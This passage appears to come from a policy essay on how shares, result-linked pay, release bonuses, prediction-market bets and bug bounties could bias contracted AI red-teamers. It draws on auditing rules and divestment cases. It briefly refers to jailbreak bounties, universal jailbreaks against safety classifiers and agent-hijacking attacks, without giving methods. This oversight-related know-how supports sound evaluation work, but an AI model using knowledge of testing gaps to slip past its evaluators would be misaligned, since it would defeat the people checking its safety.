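In the second experiment, 112 members of the public worked in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same report about a company for sale. The agents first advised their clients, then privately gave the experimenter their own valuations. They were told to be as impartial as possible and earned an extra \$3 if their valuation was within \$3 million of a panel of professors' estimate of \$14 million. The sellers' agents valued the company at \$17.6 million on average and the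 buyers' agents at \$9.8 million. Both groups estimated that their role had shifted their valuations by less than \$1 million on average, but they were about \$3 million to \$4 million from the professors' estimate.

Moore and colleagues also varied how the agents were paid. Some received a flat \$9. Others received \$3 plus either a share of the client's gain from the negotiation or whatever future business the client chose to give them, worth up to \$10. The pay scheme made no significant difference to the bias in the agents' private valuations, and even agents on a flat fee leaned toward their clients. Moore and colleagues concluded that answering to a client influenced the agents more than the money did.

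That conclusion may be too strong. The experiment had only 56 agents, and dividing them by client and payment scheme left about nine in each group. The amounts were also tiny. An agent with a share of the gains earned 50 cents for each \$1 million on the price. A study of this size could detect a gap of nearly \$8 million between buyers' and sellers' agents but could easily miss a moderate effect of pay. The result suggests that a flat fee is not enough to make someone neutral, but it is little evidence of how a tester with half a million dollars in shares would behave.

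In a third experiment, with another 112 people, Moore and colleagues paid every agent a flat fee and varied how well the agents knew their clients. Some agents never met their client, some sat beside the client but exchanged only paperwork, and some chatted with the client for a few minutes first. The agents' private valuations still differed by client, at \$16.5 million and \$11.3 million. A personal chat did not significantly increase the bias. Agents who never met their client were off by \$1.4 million in the client's favour, compared with \$3.5 million for the rest, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11). The agents were also overconfident, as about 57% bet that their valuation was within \$1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% of the valuations were.

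Moore and colleagues raise the possibility that agents did not believe their private figures but felt obliged to repeat what they had already told the client. If so, a red-teamer who tells the developer in the first week that the safeguards look solid might find it awkward to write the opposite in the third. The participants also faced no punishment for misleading answers, whereas a working auditor can be sued.

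### Sponsored studies and paid ratings

Observational evidence covers larger sums of money than the experiments do but leaves more room for other explanations. A review of drug and device research by Cochrane, a network that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, found that manufacturer-sponsored studies reach favourable results and conclusions more often than studies with other funding. Funding was not randomly assigned to these studies. Manufacturers may sponsor trials of products they already expect to do well, or test a new drug against a weak competitor, so the pattern need not mean that money distorted researchers' judgment.

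Credit ratings allow a closer comparison, because two agencies can rate the same company. Duflo and colleagues describe work by Strobl and Xia, who compared an agency paid by the companies it rates with one paid by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. The agencies may differ in other ways, but a general difference in method would not obviously make their ratings differ more where more business was at stake.

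### What carries over to red-teaming

Rewards for accuracy seem to have worked in Gujarat but failed in the experiments with buyers and sellers. The most likely reason is that the experts made different kinds of errors. Many Gujarat auditors must have known that their figures were false, and they could produce true ones by taking the measurements. The agents apparently did not know how far off they were, so a reward for accuracy did not show them what to correct. A red-teamer who stops testing early is in the auditors' position and might respond to money and checks, but one who sincerely believes that the model is safe is more like the agents and may not.

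Independent checks are also much harder to arrange. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney and compare the two numbers. A second red-teamer who finds a flaw that the first one missed has shown only that the flaw existed. In the earlier example, a tester without shares found an existing flaw 75% of the time, and a tester with \$500,000 in shares found one 50% of the time. Suppose a checker re-tests 20 models from each tester, and 40% of the models have a flaw. If the checker finds 75% of flaws, regardless of whether the first tester found them, the checker would expect to expose about 1.5 misses by the tester without shares and 3 by the tester with shares. With numbers that small, an unlucky diligent tester could easily look worse than a slack one, and bonuses based on such results would often reward the wrong person.

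A client could instead plant a weakness in the test version of a model, so that the right answer is known, and see whether the tester reports it. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal, in which an employer secretly changes something at random and checks whether the person responsible for monitoring it notices. The same two testers would find about 7.5 and 5 out of ten planted flaws if these were as hard to find as the real ones. That condition is difficult to meet because the client can plant only weaknesses it has already thought of, while a good red-teamer is hired to find the others.

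The forensic experiments are most relevant to how testers grade what they find. Experts' scores shifted more on the instrument that left more to their judgment, so a tester's opinion of how serious a partial jailbreak is seems more exposed to bias than her count of refusals on a fixed list. The experiments are much less relevant to how testers search for failures, because every forensic expert received the same complete files and could not miss a document by stopping early. The German participants' choice of evidence is the closest comparison to such a search, but they too chose from a file that someone else had compiled.

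Red-teamers may be less biased because their clients hire them to break the model and their reputations may depend on succeeding, so loyalty to the role could make them try harder. But this may not be enough to prevent bias. The accountants' job was also to challenge the company's figures, and they still accepted the figures more often when they imagined the company as their client.

Better reports may also have less effect than they did in Gujarat, where the dirtiest plants reduced their pollution under a regulator that could cut off their electricity. Red-teamers usually report to the developer, which decides for itself whether to release the model, and paying them from a central pool would not change that.

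There is still little direct evidence on how conflicts of interest affect AI testers, but an experiment looks feasible. Researchers could give experienced red-teamers the same model with several planted weaknesses, then randomly offer some a flat fee and others a bonus if the model passed. They would need to log every attempt, because they could not tell from the number of weaknesses reported whether testers offered the bonus had searched less, searched in the wrong places or found weaknesses and not reported them.

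## Shares in the developer: bans, divestment and recusal

No one has run such an experiment yet, so developers and evaluators have to decide without one whether a tester may own shares. They can draw on a debate about how AI companies pay their staff, the examples of a few people who sold their holdings, and the rules for financial auditors.

### Paying evaluators in cash

In 2024 Adam Scholl, who writes about AI safety, argued that AI companies should pay their risk evaluators in cash instead of equity. The companies pay nearly all their staff substantially in equity, including the people who decide whether a new model is safe to build and release. That equity would probably lose value if the company stopped building or releasing models, so almost everyone whose job is to warn about unsafe models stands to lose a large sum by doing so. Scholl called this an extreme conflict of interest and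 thought it simple to avoid.

His argument concerns employees, but it applies more easily to contractors. Equity helps a company keep employees for years, and a company that replaced it for evaluators would need a separate pay scale and would have to decide who belonged on it. A contracted red-teamer usually works for a fee rather than equity. If she acquired shares in the developer some other way, it can hire someone else for that job without ending her career. Contractors' shares are harder to discover, though, because a developer knows what equity it has granted its staff but can't see a contractor's brokerage account.

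Defenders of equity for testers reply that a warning means more from someone who loses money by giving it. This is plausible for an opinion, such as a judgment that a whole launch is too risky, because colleagues may suspect the speaker of exaggerating. It matters much less for a jailbreak, because the developer can rerun the attack and see the forbidden output, whoever found it. Nobody can check a report that found no problems that way, so readers have to trust that the tester tried hard, and her shares give them a reason to doubt it.

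Equity may also help evaluators keep the trust of their colleagues, who might otherwise see them as a rival faction and resist a costly decision. Critics answer that companies should decide in advance how to respond to each level of risk, so that the outcome does not depend on how loyal the evaluator seems. But companies may not have such plans, and a well-liked evaluator may have more influence. An outside red-teamer, however, is not a colleague, and outsiders who read her report have little reason to want her to be one.

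Replacing evaluators' equity with cash would cost developers more cash each year. One participant in the debate estimated that large AI companies paid a mid-level engineer \$800,000 to \$900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Paying 1,000 such people entirely in cash would take roughly another \$600 million a year, but evaluators are a small fraction of the staff, and 50 of them would need about \$30 million. Contractors already on cash fees would add no extra cost. Anthropic held \$131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at \$111.50, breaching \$2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), although it had also committed to about \$895 billion of purchases and leases.

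### Carlsmith's decision to take the equity

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, decided to accept Anthropic equity when he took a job working on the character of its Claude models. He agreed with Scholl that the conflict of interest was real. Equity could bias someone's assessment of a model, and even without bias it could give them a reason to put shareholders' interests ahead of the world's. He also saw value in being visibly free of the conflict.

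But he thought the sum was too large to turn down casually. He could donate part of it, and the rest would give him security, the freedom to choose later jobs, and money for his own projects and his family. He planned to accept the equity for now, assuming he stayed long enough for it to vest (become his), and to sell it or give it up if he later decided he should. In the meantime he would try to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares fall.

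Carlsmith was less sure what the general policy should be. A company could pay everyone in cash, or only its safety staff, without lowering anyone's total pay. If it does neither, safety staff can avoid the conflict of interest only by giving up a large part of their income, which would make safety jobs less attractive than other jobs at the company.

Scholl considered it a basic precaution that someone in such a role should not stand to lose huge sums if their evaluation suggested a model was unsafe. Critics also doubted that good character was enough protection, since people will rarely recognise a particular decision as the dangerous one, and honourable people can rationalise when the facts are ambiguous.

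Another Anthropic employee who held equity answered that it had never seemed to matter when they argued internally for something commercially costly, and that friends and colleagues were a much larger source of bias. The first part of this answer is weak, because people often underestimate such effects in themselves, as the agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments did. The second part is stronger and supports using outsiders, who spend less time among the developer's staff, but it doesn't justify letting them hold shares.

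Most of Carlsmith's reasons do not apply to a contractor. He was weighing a job and the wealth that came with it, whereas a contractor who turns down one engagement loses a few weeks' fees. The exception is a contractor who used to work for the developer and still has her shares. She faces much the same choice as he did, except that she can keep the shares and recuse herself from testing that developer's models.

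### Which holdings count

A rule that mentioned only shares would miss many of the ways in which a red-teamer's wealth can follow the developer's.

| Holding | How it ties her to the developer | Whether she can get rid of it |
|---|---|---|
| Listed shares | Their value follows the market price | Usually within a day, unless a contract or inside information prevents it |
| Unlisted shares, including a former employee's vested equity | Their value follows what investors will pay for the company | Often only when the developer allows a sale |
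| Options | They give her the right to buy shares at a fixed price | Rarely by selling them, but she can buy the shares and sell those, or give the options up |
| Unvested grants | She will own the shares later if she meets the conditions | Only by giving them up |
| A husband's or child's shares | Her household gains or loses | Only if the relative agrees to sell |
| A stake in a venture fund | The fund owns part of the developer | Often not until the fund sells its own stake |
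| An index fund | The developer is one of many companies in it | Yes, but a replacement fund may own the developer too |
| Shares in a large investor or supplier | That company gains when the developer grows | Yes, if they are listed |
| Shares pledged to charity | A cause she cares about gains or loses | She has already promised them, but the charity may have to wait |

When a share price changes, the value of an option to buy the share changes by a larger percentage. If a share trades at \$100, an option to buy it immediately for \$60 is worth about \$40. When the share falls by 5%, the option loses the same \$5, which is an eighth of its value. A rule should therefore count a red-teamer's options by how much she would lose if the share price fell, rather than by what she paid for them, which may have been nothing.

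Family holdings are awkward because a tester cannot sell shares that belong to somebody else. If her husband refuses to sell his, a rule can only keep her off the job. Selling would not always help much. A tester married to the developer's president would have a conflict of interest even if the couple owned no shares.

An index fund gives a tester only a very small stake in the developer. If the developer makes up 3% of a fund in which she has \$100,000, she indirectly owns \$3,000 of the developer, and a 5% fall in the developer's share price costs her \$150. Banning such funds would exclude many people with ordinary pensions and remove almost no incentive to favor the developer.

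Shares in a developer's large investors and suppliers are harder to classify. The Tech Portal reports that Amazon and Google each held Anthropic stakes worth more than \$100 billion when it listed. If an investor is worth \$2.5 trillion and holds \$100 billion of a developer, a 5% fall in the developer's value reduces the investor's value by 0.2%. A tester with \$500,000 in the investor's shares would then lose \$1,000, compared with \$25,000 if she held the same amount in the developer's shares. Chip suppliers can also benefit from a developer's growth without owning its shares, because they sell more chips when it expands. Some suppliers are investors too. AMD, Broadcom, Nvidia and TSMC joined Alphabet and Microsoft in buying \$26 billion of Anthropic shares alongside the public offering.

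A tester who pledges shares to charity no longer stands to gain personally, but may still want the charity to receive as much as possible. An employer's matching scheme can raise the amount at stake. According to an Anthropic employee, the company matches some early employees' donated equity three to one. If the match also comes in shares, a pledge of \$100,000 makes \$400,000 of charitable money depend on the share price.

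### How Hogarth and Barnes gave up their shares

In June 2023, the UK government made Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI companies, chair of its Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became the AI Security Institute. Although he was not a contracted red-teamer, he faced the same conflict of interest. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) sets out what he agreed with the department's most senior civil servant.

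Four of his investments fell directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, the image-generation company Stability AI and two smaller firms, Conjecture and Lakera. He divested his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and in Faculty, an AI company the department considered out of scope.

The agreed sale price was the shares' value in June 2023, when he became chair, rather than at the time of sale. The department's reason was that he should gain nothing from later events. Suppose a holding was worth £1 million in June 2023 and £3 million when the sale went through. At the later price, he would have made £2 million while leading a body whose work could affect the company's reputation, and he would have had a reason to sell slowly. With the price fixed at £1 million, he would have had nothing to gain or lose from later changes in the share price, even before the sale was complete.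 Such a deal is easy to arrange after the shares have risen, because any buyer would be happy to pay the old price, but after a fall somebody would have to make up the difference.

For Stability AI, Hogarth instead arranged to receive no personal financial gain from his shareholding, which suggests that he kept the shares in some form. The department does not describe the arrangement. He might, for example, have promised any proceeds to someone else, which would remove his own profit but not any interest he had in the recipient.

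Recusal covered much of what Hogarth could not sell. He agreed to stay out of procurement decisions about companies he held an interest in, and not to pass non-public information to his outside businesses. He remained a general partner at Plural, an investment firm, but recused himself from its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope. He also agreed to have no direct economic interest in those companies, except as a passive minority investor in a pooled fund. That exception is reasonable for a broad fund, but a small fund that had done well from one AI company could still leave him with a substantial stake. The department also recorded that his spouse had invested in companies outside the institute's scope.

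Beth Barnes left OpenAI with equity and founded METR, which evaluates OpenAI's models among others. She later sold all of the equity to minimise any real or perceived conflict with METR's work, but not as early as she wanted, because she could sell only occasionally. OpenAI did not let her donate the shares, put them in a donor-advised fund (an account for later gifts to charity) or give them to another employee. In September 2021, while she still could not sell, she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of any OpenAI equity.

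Such a pledge is a useful second best. If a tester holds \$500,000 in shares and pledges 80%, her own stake is \$100,000. In the earlier illustration, where a finding lowers the price by 5%, she would search for 64 hours instead of 35. A tester with no shares would search for 69. This assumes she doesn't care how much the charity receives, but someone who chose to make the pledge probably does.

Unlisted shares can also give the developer some power over a former employee who red-teams it, because she may hesitate to annoy the people who decide when she can next sell. Barnes wrote that she was fairly sure it had never occurred to her that OpenAI could take back her equity or prevent her from selling it, so the possibility probably did not influence her. A tester who had thought of it might be more cautious.

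Recusal would have been a poor substitute in Barnes's case. A METR researcher with OpenAI shares could work on other developers' models, and the evaluator Apollo Research also uses recusal. But the head of an evaluator supervises everyone else's work, so Barnes would have had to give up a large part of her job to stay out of everything that concerned OpenAI. Recusal is simpler for a contractor who works alone, because it just means declining the contract.

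### The rule for financial auditors

The US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has a detailed rule on what auditors may own, Rule 2-01 of Regulation S-X. The SEC's *Revision of the Commission’s Auditor Independence Requirements* modernised the rule in 2000, partly to deal with investments by auditors and their families. In the version published by the SEC (2021), the general test covers both actual independence and the appearance of it. The auditor must be capable of objective and impartial judgment, and a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts must think so too.

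An auditor is not independent if she has any direct investment in a client, including stocks, bonds, options or other securities. The more recent text of the SEC's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants* has the same wording.

The total ban on owning an audit client's shares applies to the accounting firm, to "covered persons" within it and to their spouses, partners and dependants. Covered persons include the audit team and everyone who supervises the audit, up to the firm's chief executive. They also include partners in the lead partner's office, and partners and managers who do ten hours or more of other work for the client. A junior accountant in another office may own up to 5% of the client's shares. In red-teaming, the same ban would cover the people who attack the model, those who review their report and the head of the firm.

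The rule treats indirect investments more leniently. A stake held through a fund counts as direct if the auditor helps choose the fund's investments, or if the fund is not diversified and has at least 20% of its money in the client. Otherwise the rule bans the stake only if it is material (large enough to matter). Owning up to 5% of a diversified fund does not count as material, so an auditor can keep an ordinary index fund. A red-teamer would break this rule if she had any money in a venture fund that had put a quarter of its assets into the developer she was testing.

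The rule also bars a covered person from owning shares in any investor that has significant influence over the client and for which the stake in the client is material. This may or may not rule out Amazon shares for someone testing Anthropic. Amazon's stake is huge, but The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic's co-founders control 50.1% of the vote and that a separate trust elects four of its seven directors, so Amazon may have little influence as a shareholder. This part of the rule would not cover a chip supplier with no stake in Anthropic.

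The timing rules for auditors would need one change for red-teaming. An auditor taking on a new client must dispose of any forbidden holding before she signs the engagement letter or starts work, whichever comes first, and this would work well for red-teamers. But an auditor who inherits shares or receives them as an unsolicited gift has up to 30 days to sell, counted from when she knows about them and has the right to sell. A red-team job may last only three weeks, so under the same rule a red-teamer could inherit a large holding in the developer on the first day and finish the test before she had to sell. A red-teaming rule should make her step aside until she has sold.

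### A total ban or a threshold

A threshold would let testers keep small holdings. The US drug regulator, for instance, has a dollar threshold for clinical investigators' shares in the companies whose products they study. In the earlier illustration, a tester with \$50,000 in shares loses \$2,500 by finding a flaw. She works for 67 hours instead of 69, and the chance that a flaw remains after her clean report is 15% instead of 14%. If the illustration is roughly right, banning holdings smaller than \$50,000 would prevent very little slackness.

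A ban can also exclude the best person for the job. Suppose a former employee knows the developer's systems so well that she finds flaws 50% faster than other testers. With \$50,000 in shares, she would find an existing flaw about 82% of the time, compared with 75% for an ordinary tester without shares. With \$500,000, she would find it only 67% of the time, so the ordinary tester would be better. If she sold her shares, she would find it 83% of the time, and the client could hire her without lifting the ban. The ban therefore leaves the client with a worse tester only if she cannot or will not sell.

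Thresholds are also awkward to administer, because someone has to value the holding and its value can change during the test. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. According to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*, they were issued at \$83, reached \$115 that day and closed about 17% above the issue price. A tester with 500 shares would have held \$41,500 at the issue price, \$57,500 at the peak and about \$48,600 at the close, so under a \$50,000 limit she would have been eligible, ineligible and eligible again within a day. Shares in an unlisted company have no daily price. The same \$50,000 may also be trivial to one tester and most of another's savings.

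The illustration leaves out unnoticed bias, so a \$50,000 holding may be more harmful than the figures suggest. Readers would also need to know the threshold and trust someone's valuation of her shares, whereas "she owns none" is easy to understand.

The SEC's combination seems the better model for a contracted red-teamer. She would be banned from keeping any direct holdings that she can sell, but diversified funds would be exempt. Selling shares before the job would cost her little. If she cannot sell them, the client can keep her off that developer's models or, if it badly needs her, try something like Hogarth's fixed price.

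### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic is now listed on Nasdaq, but OpenAI is still private. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI had delayed its initial public offering (IPO) to the first half of 2027. A former OpenAI employee may therefore still have to wait for a chance to sell shares, as Barnes did.

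A listing creates a daily market for a company's shares, but not all existing shareholders can sell immediately. Most of Anthropic's shareholders agreed to lock-ups, contracts that prevent them from selling for up to 180 days, or up to 365 for the co-founders and the largest holders. These restrictions lift in stages. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists former employees and consultants among those who can sell shares in the first stages. Some outsiders who have worked for Anthropic therefore presumably own shares in it, though they may not include red-teamers.

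Mint's *Anthropic’s \$81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* describes a further restriction on current employees. They could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company's first quarterly results, early in 2027. After that, most must use a preset trading plan, a written commitment to the number of shares, the price and the date of each sale. Many must then wait at least 60 days before the first sale. At a constant price, an employee with \$500,000 in shares could sell \$50,000 on the first day and \$175,000 after the results, and would need a plan for the remaining \$275,000. If she left to become a red-teamer, she might still own a large stake in her old employer for months, even if she wanted to sell all of it.

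Anthropic shares have become much easier to buy since the company's listing. Previously, a red-teamer would usually have acquired them through a job, a private investment or a specialised fund. Now she needs only a brokerage account. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that up to 20% of the shares in the offering were for retail investors. Anthropic could also become eligible for the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days, and funds that follow the index would then buy its shares on behalf of people who never chose them. A declaration signed a year ago is therefore no longer enough. A tester should confirm her holdings before each job and agree not to buy the developer's shares until it has published the results or decided on the release.

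Listing also makes insider trading a practical concern. US securities-fraud law covers unlisted shares too, but a tester has few opportunities to trade them. Once the shares trade daily, a red-teamer who discovers a serious flaw may have information that would move the price and that other investors lack. If she sells before the news is public, or tips off a friend who sells, she may be breaking the law, particularly if she has signed a confidentiality agreement.

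A ban should require red-teamers to sell any shares in the developer before they get access to the model. If a client discovers halfway through a test that a red-teamer owns shares and tells her to sell immediately, it may be telling her to trade on inside information. It is safer for her to leave the test and keep the shares until what she knows is public or out of date.

A preset trading plan would not solve the problem. It reduces the risk of insider trading, because once the red-teamer has fixed the terms, she can't rush to sell after finding a flaw. But she still owns the shares until the sale date, and the agreed price is normally a minimum, so she gains if a clean report keeps the market price up. Under Hogarth's arrangement, by contrast, he already knew what he would receive, even though the sale could take time.

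If the developer is publicly listed, a tester can also bet on its share price falling, for example by buying put options, which gain value when the price drops. She would then profit from finding a flaw or exaggerating a minor one. Trading on what she found could be illegal, but a bet placed before the test would give her the same incentive. A ban on owning the developer's shares should therefore also cover bets against them.

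## Pay that depends on the findings or the release

A red-teamer who owns no shares can still profit from a clean report if her contract pays more for one. Result-dependent pay varies with what she finds or concludes, and deployment-linked pay varies with whether or when the developer releases the model. Of the five schemes below, only the flat fee and the hourly rate depend on neither the findings nor the release.

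| Payment | What it rewards | What it discourages | How she can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | Finishing the job | Hours beyond what the contract requires | Stop early, or log many attacks that take little effort |
| Hourly rate | Time spent | Finishing quickly | Work slowly, or sit on a flaw that would end the job |
| Bounty per finding | Flaws that meet the payer's criteria | Work that earns nothing, such as confirming that a safeguard holds | Split one flaw into several, or overstate its severity |
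| Fee conditional on a favourable conclusion | A clean report | Searching, and reporting what she finds | Write the clean report without searching |
| Bonus for an on-time release | A launch on schedule | Serious findings, late findings and requests for more time | Call the flaw minor, or report it after the launch |

A flat fee gives her no extra reason to search, so her effort depends on other things, such as her reputation. An hourly rate offsets the cost of her time. In the earlier effort model, pay of \$80 an hour cuts that cost from \$100 an hour to \$20, and she works for 150 hours instead of 69. At the same rate, a tester with \$500,000 in shares would work for 115 hours instead of 35. At \$100 an hour or more, either of them would work for as long as the client allowed, so the contract needs a limit on hours. The model includes only the number of hours, though, and an hourly rate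 gives her no reason to use them well.

### A bonus for shipping on time

Suppose the client promises a bonus $B$ if the model ships on schedule, and a serious finding is certain to prevent that. With the other symbols as in the effort model, her expected gain is

$$U(e)=B+q\,(1-\exp(-ke))(b-B)-ce$$

The $B$ at the front does not change with her hours, so it does not affect how long she works. The rest is the shareholder's formula, with the bonus replacing the loss on her shares. A \$25,000 bonus therefore has the same effect as a \$500,000 stake that falls 5%. In both cases, finding the flaw costs her \$25,000, and she stops after about 35 hours.

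| Pay added to a flat fee | Hours worked | Chance of finding an existing flaw | Chance that a flaw remains after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69 | 75% | 14% |
| \$80 an hour | 150 | 95% | 3% |
| \$25,000 bounty for a serious flaw | 90 | 83% | 10% |
| \$25,000 bonus for an on-time release | 35 | 50% | 25% |
| \$50,000 for a clean report | 0 | 0% | 40% |

A bonus is in some ways worse than the shares, because it does the same harm even when a finding would barely move the share price. The shares can also fall later if a flaw she missed comes to light, but by then she has already received her bonus. The client could then demand the bonus back. If a missed flaw has a 30% chance of coming to light, the risk of repayment would raise her effort from 35 hours to 48, still well short of 69.

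A finding would not always cost her the bonus, so that assumption is too strong. If a finding lowers the chance of an on-time launch from 90% to 70%, she loses an average of \$5,000, a fifth of the bonus, and works for 64 hours. She would lose little by reporting a flaw early enough for a fix, as SecureBio did, but a lot by reporting one in the last week or one that takes months to repair.

A contract could in effect pay a red-teamer a bonus for finding nothing, though few clients would call it that. The clause could look quite ordinary, for example if it made the last third of her fee payable "on launch".

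### Bets on the release date

A tester can also create the same incentive as a release bonus by betting on the release date without the client's knowledge. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that typically pay \$1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose a contract on a model's release by 30 June costs 60 cents. For \$15,000 she can buy 25,000 contracts, which pay \$25,000 if the model is released in time. A finding that delays the release past that date then costs her \$25,000, just as it would under the bonus. If she bets on a delay instead, she has an incentive to find flaws, but also to exaggerate them.

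People have already bet sums of this size on OpenAI's releases. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* describes 13 accounts that together bet \$309,486 on the launch date of the company's browser, an average of about \$24,000 each. All 13 opened within 40 hours of the launch. Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* reports that four accounts made over \$13,000 between them in December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 two days before the deadline they had bet on. These bettors may have been employees, outside testers or just lucky. But Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* relays a WIRED report that OpenAI dismissed an employee for using its confidential information on these markets.

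METR's confidentiality policy lists forecasting on public prediction markets as an easy way to slip up when staff may have inside knowledge of the topic. METR's concern is leaks. Trading data on these markets is public, so a bet can reveal what the bettor knows, as Mondaq's *Sports Event Contracts And The Risk Of Information Leakage* explains for sport. The article treats manipulation as a separate risk, such as a referee changing his calls to win a bet. Like the referee, a red-teamer can both know about and influence the outcome, because her report can change the release date.

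US law may apply to some of this. Legal 500's *Prediction Markets And Market Misconduct* (2026) warns that trading on confidential information in breach of a duty, or trying to influence the event itself, could lead to discipline, legal liability or a criminal conviction. Prosecutors' first cases are against people who allegedly traded on what they knew. In May 2026 they charged a Google engineer who allegedly made about \$1.2 million by trading on unreleased data about the year's most popular searches, according to National Law Review's *New Bets, New Risks*. The article also lists product-release dates as information that employees could exploit.

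The nearest parallel to a contracted tester comes from auditing. InternetUA's *Ставки на Polymarket принесли азартному гравцю $22 тис* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report on a group of linked Polymarket accounts that won about \$22,000 by betting on the results of 18 companies audited by KPMG. The accounts lost only one of 42 bets on these companies and did much worse on companies with other auditors. US authorities were reportedly preparing charges against a KPMG employee.

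A tester who bets on the release before the test starts, like one who bets against the developer's shares, has misused no information. A ban therefore has to cover bets on the release too, in either direction.

### What bounties reward

A bounty pays a red-teamer for finding flaws, which gives her an incentive opposed to the developer's interest in a clean report. The largest jailbreak rewards are for universal jailbreaks in biology. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to \$35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets past Constitutional Classifiers, the system that guards its models against such attacks. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled its equivalent reward to \$50,000.

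Developers run separate programmes for other flaws. OpenAI's safety bounty covers problems such as a stranger's text hijacking an agent, and SecurityWeek puts its top reward at \$7,500. Google's AI programme, which began in October 2025, pays up to \$20,000, or \$30,000 with bonuses (McDade, 2025, *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*). Neither covers ordinary jailbreaks. Rewards for conventional software vulnerabilities can be far higher. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) lists base rewards of up to \$30,000 for critical flaws in OpenAI's main products and up to \$100,000 for exceptional ones.

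The relative size of these rewards affects what testers look for, so a programme that pays by the number of flaws found will get mostly easy ones. Suppose a tester can find a minor jailbreak every two hours and a universal one every 50 hours on average. If minor ones pay \$500 each, she earns \$250 an hour from them, so a universal jailbreak has to pay more than \$12,500 to be worth her time. It probably has to pay much more, because she has a 37% chance of finding no universal jailbreak in 50 hours.

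Anthropic and OpenAI avoid this by reserving the full reward for universal jailbreaks, but then most participants earn nothing. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes an earlier contest with 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams shared \$55,000, or about \$160 per participant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered its \$25,000 only to the first person whose single prompt got answers to all five test questions. If 100 equally good testers compete for that prize and one is sure to win, each can expect \$250 on average. That gives each tester little reason to search for long, although 100 short searches may still test many different attacks.

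Paying only the first finder also discards some useful evidence. If five people independently find the same flaw, it is probably easy to find, and an attacker may find it too. But four of the five go unpaid, so they may not bother next time.

Participants can also exploit a bounty by submitting weak or duplicate reports. The open-source project curl ended its bounty in January 2026 after receiving a large number of unreliable reports, many of them written with AI, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. Anthropic's security bounty requires a working demonstration and pays once for all vulnerabilities that stem from the same underlying issue, so participants gain nothing by reporting them separately. OpenAI pays up to 15% more for reproducible proof.

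Such conditions can also exclude real dangers. In its safety bounty, OpenAI (2026) accepts an attack that hijacks an agent only if it works at least half the time. An attack that works 40% of the time earns nothing, but a criminal who tried it five times would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent.

A demonstration proves that a flaw exists, but someone still has to judge how bad it is. The finder wants a high grade because it pays more. In OpenAI's example, a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click would now earn \$51,577 instead of \$6,500. The developer wants a low grade, more because a critical flaw is embarrassing and may delay a release than to save on the bounty, which is trivial for a large company. The developer also sets the grade. Anthropic grades jailbreaks with an internal rubric at its "sole" discretion,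 and OpenAI decides which partial successes deserve anything. A developer known to be stingy would lose its best participants, which limits how much it can underrate flaws. But participants in Anthropic's jailbreak programme may not describe even a fixed jailbreak without permission, so outsiders would have trouble telling whether it grades fairly.

An unclaimed bounty is also harder to interpret than a clean report, because nobody was obliged to try. It is easier to interpret with figures on how much effort people made. Anthropic estimated in *Constitutional Classifiers* that 183 participants in an early bounty spent more than 3,000 hours on it. OpenAI disclosed less about the effort made by the four organisations that attacked Astra.

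### A bounty on top of a flat fee

A contract could combine a fee that covers the tester's time with a bounty for any serious flaw she finds. In the model, adding a \$25,000 bounty raises her effort from 69 to 90 hours and lowers the chance that a flaw remains after her clean report from 14% to 10%. The bounty would also exactly offset a 5% loss on \$500,000 in shares. A reader who knew about the bounty would have more reason to believe a clean report, because the tester would have earned more by finding a serious flaw.

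The objection to bounties is that a tester who earns more for finding problems is not neutral either. The evaluators Apollo Research and SecureBio ban pay that depends on results, as does California. Bans worded this generally would seem to cover bounties as well as fees for a clean report. A developer that disliked a finding could also point out that the tester had earned \$25,000 for it.

How much a bounty threatens a red-teamer's independence depends on what the client hires her to do. If she only has to produce attacks, the developer can rerun each one, so she has little room to mislead anyone except about severity. If she also has to judge whether the model is safe enough to release, nobody can check that judgment by rerunning it, and the bounty may make it too harsh. A bounty on top of a flat fee therefore seems compatible with independence when she is looking for attacks, but not when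 she is judging the model's overall safety. A client who wanted both could pay one group bounties to attack the model and another a flat fee to assess the results.

Even as an incentive to search, the bounty works only if she expects to receive it. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer will reject a valid finding, the \$25,000 is worth \$12,500 to her and she works for about 80 hours instead of 90. It would be better for the contract to fix the criteria for paying the bounty in advance and have a third party apply them. If her bounties depend on the developer's goodwill, a tester may also avoid doing other things that would annoy it.

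The accuracy bonus in Gujarat avoided this problem because it did not depend on whether a reading favored the factory. The nearest equivalent in red-teaming is a bonus for finding planted weaknesses. It would reward diligence without giving the red-teamer a reason to exaggerate real flaws, but she might spend her time looking for the planted ones.

### The disclosure rule for drug trials

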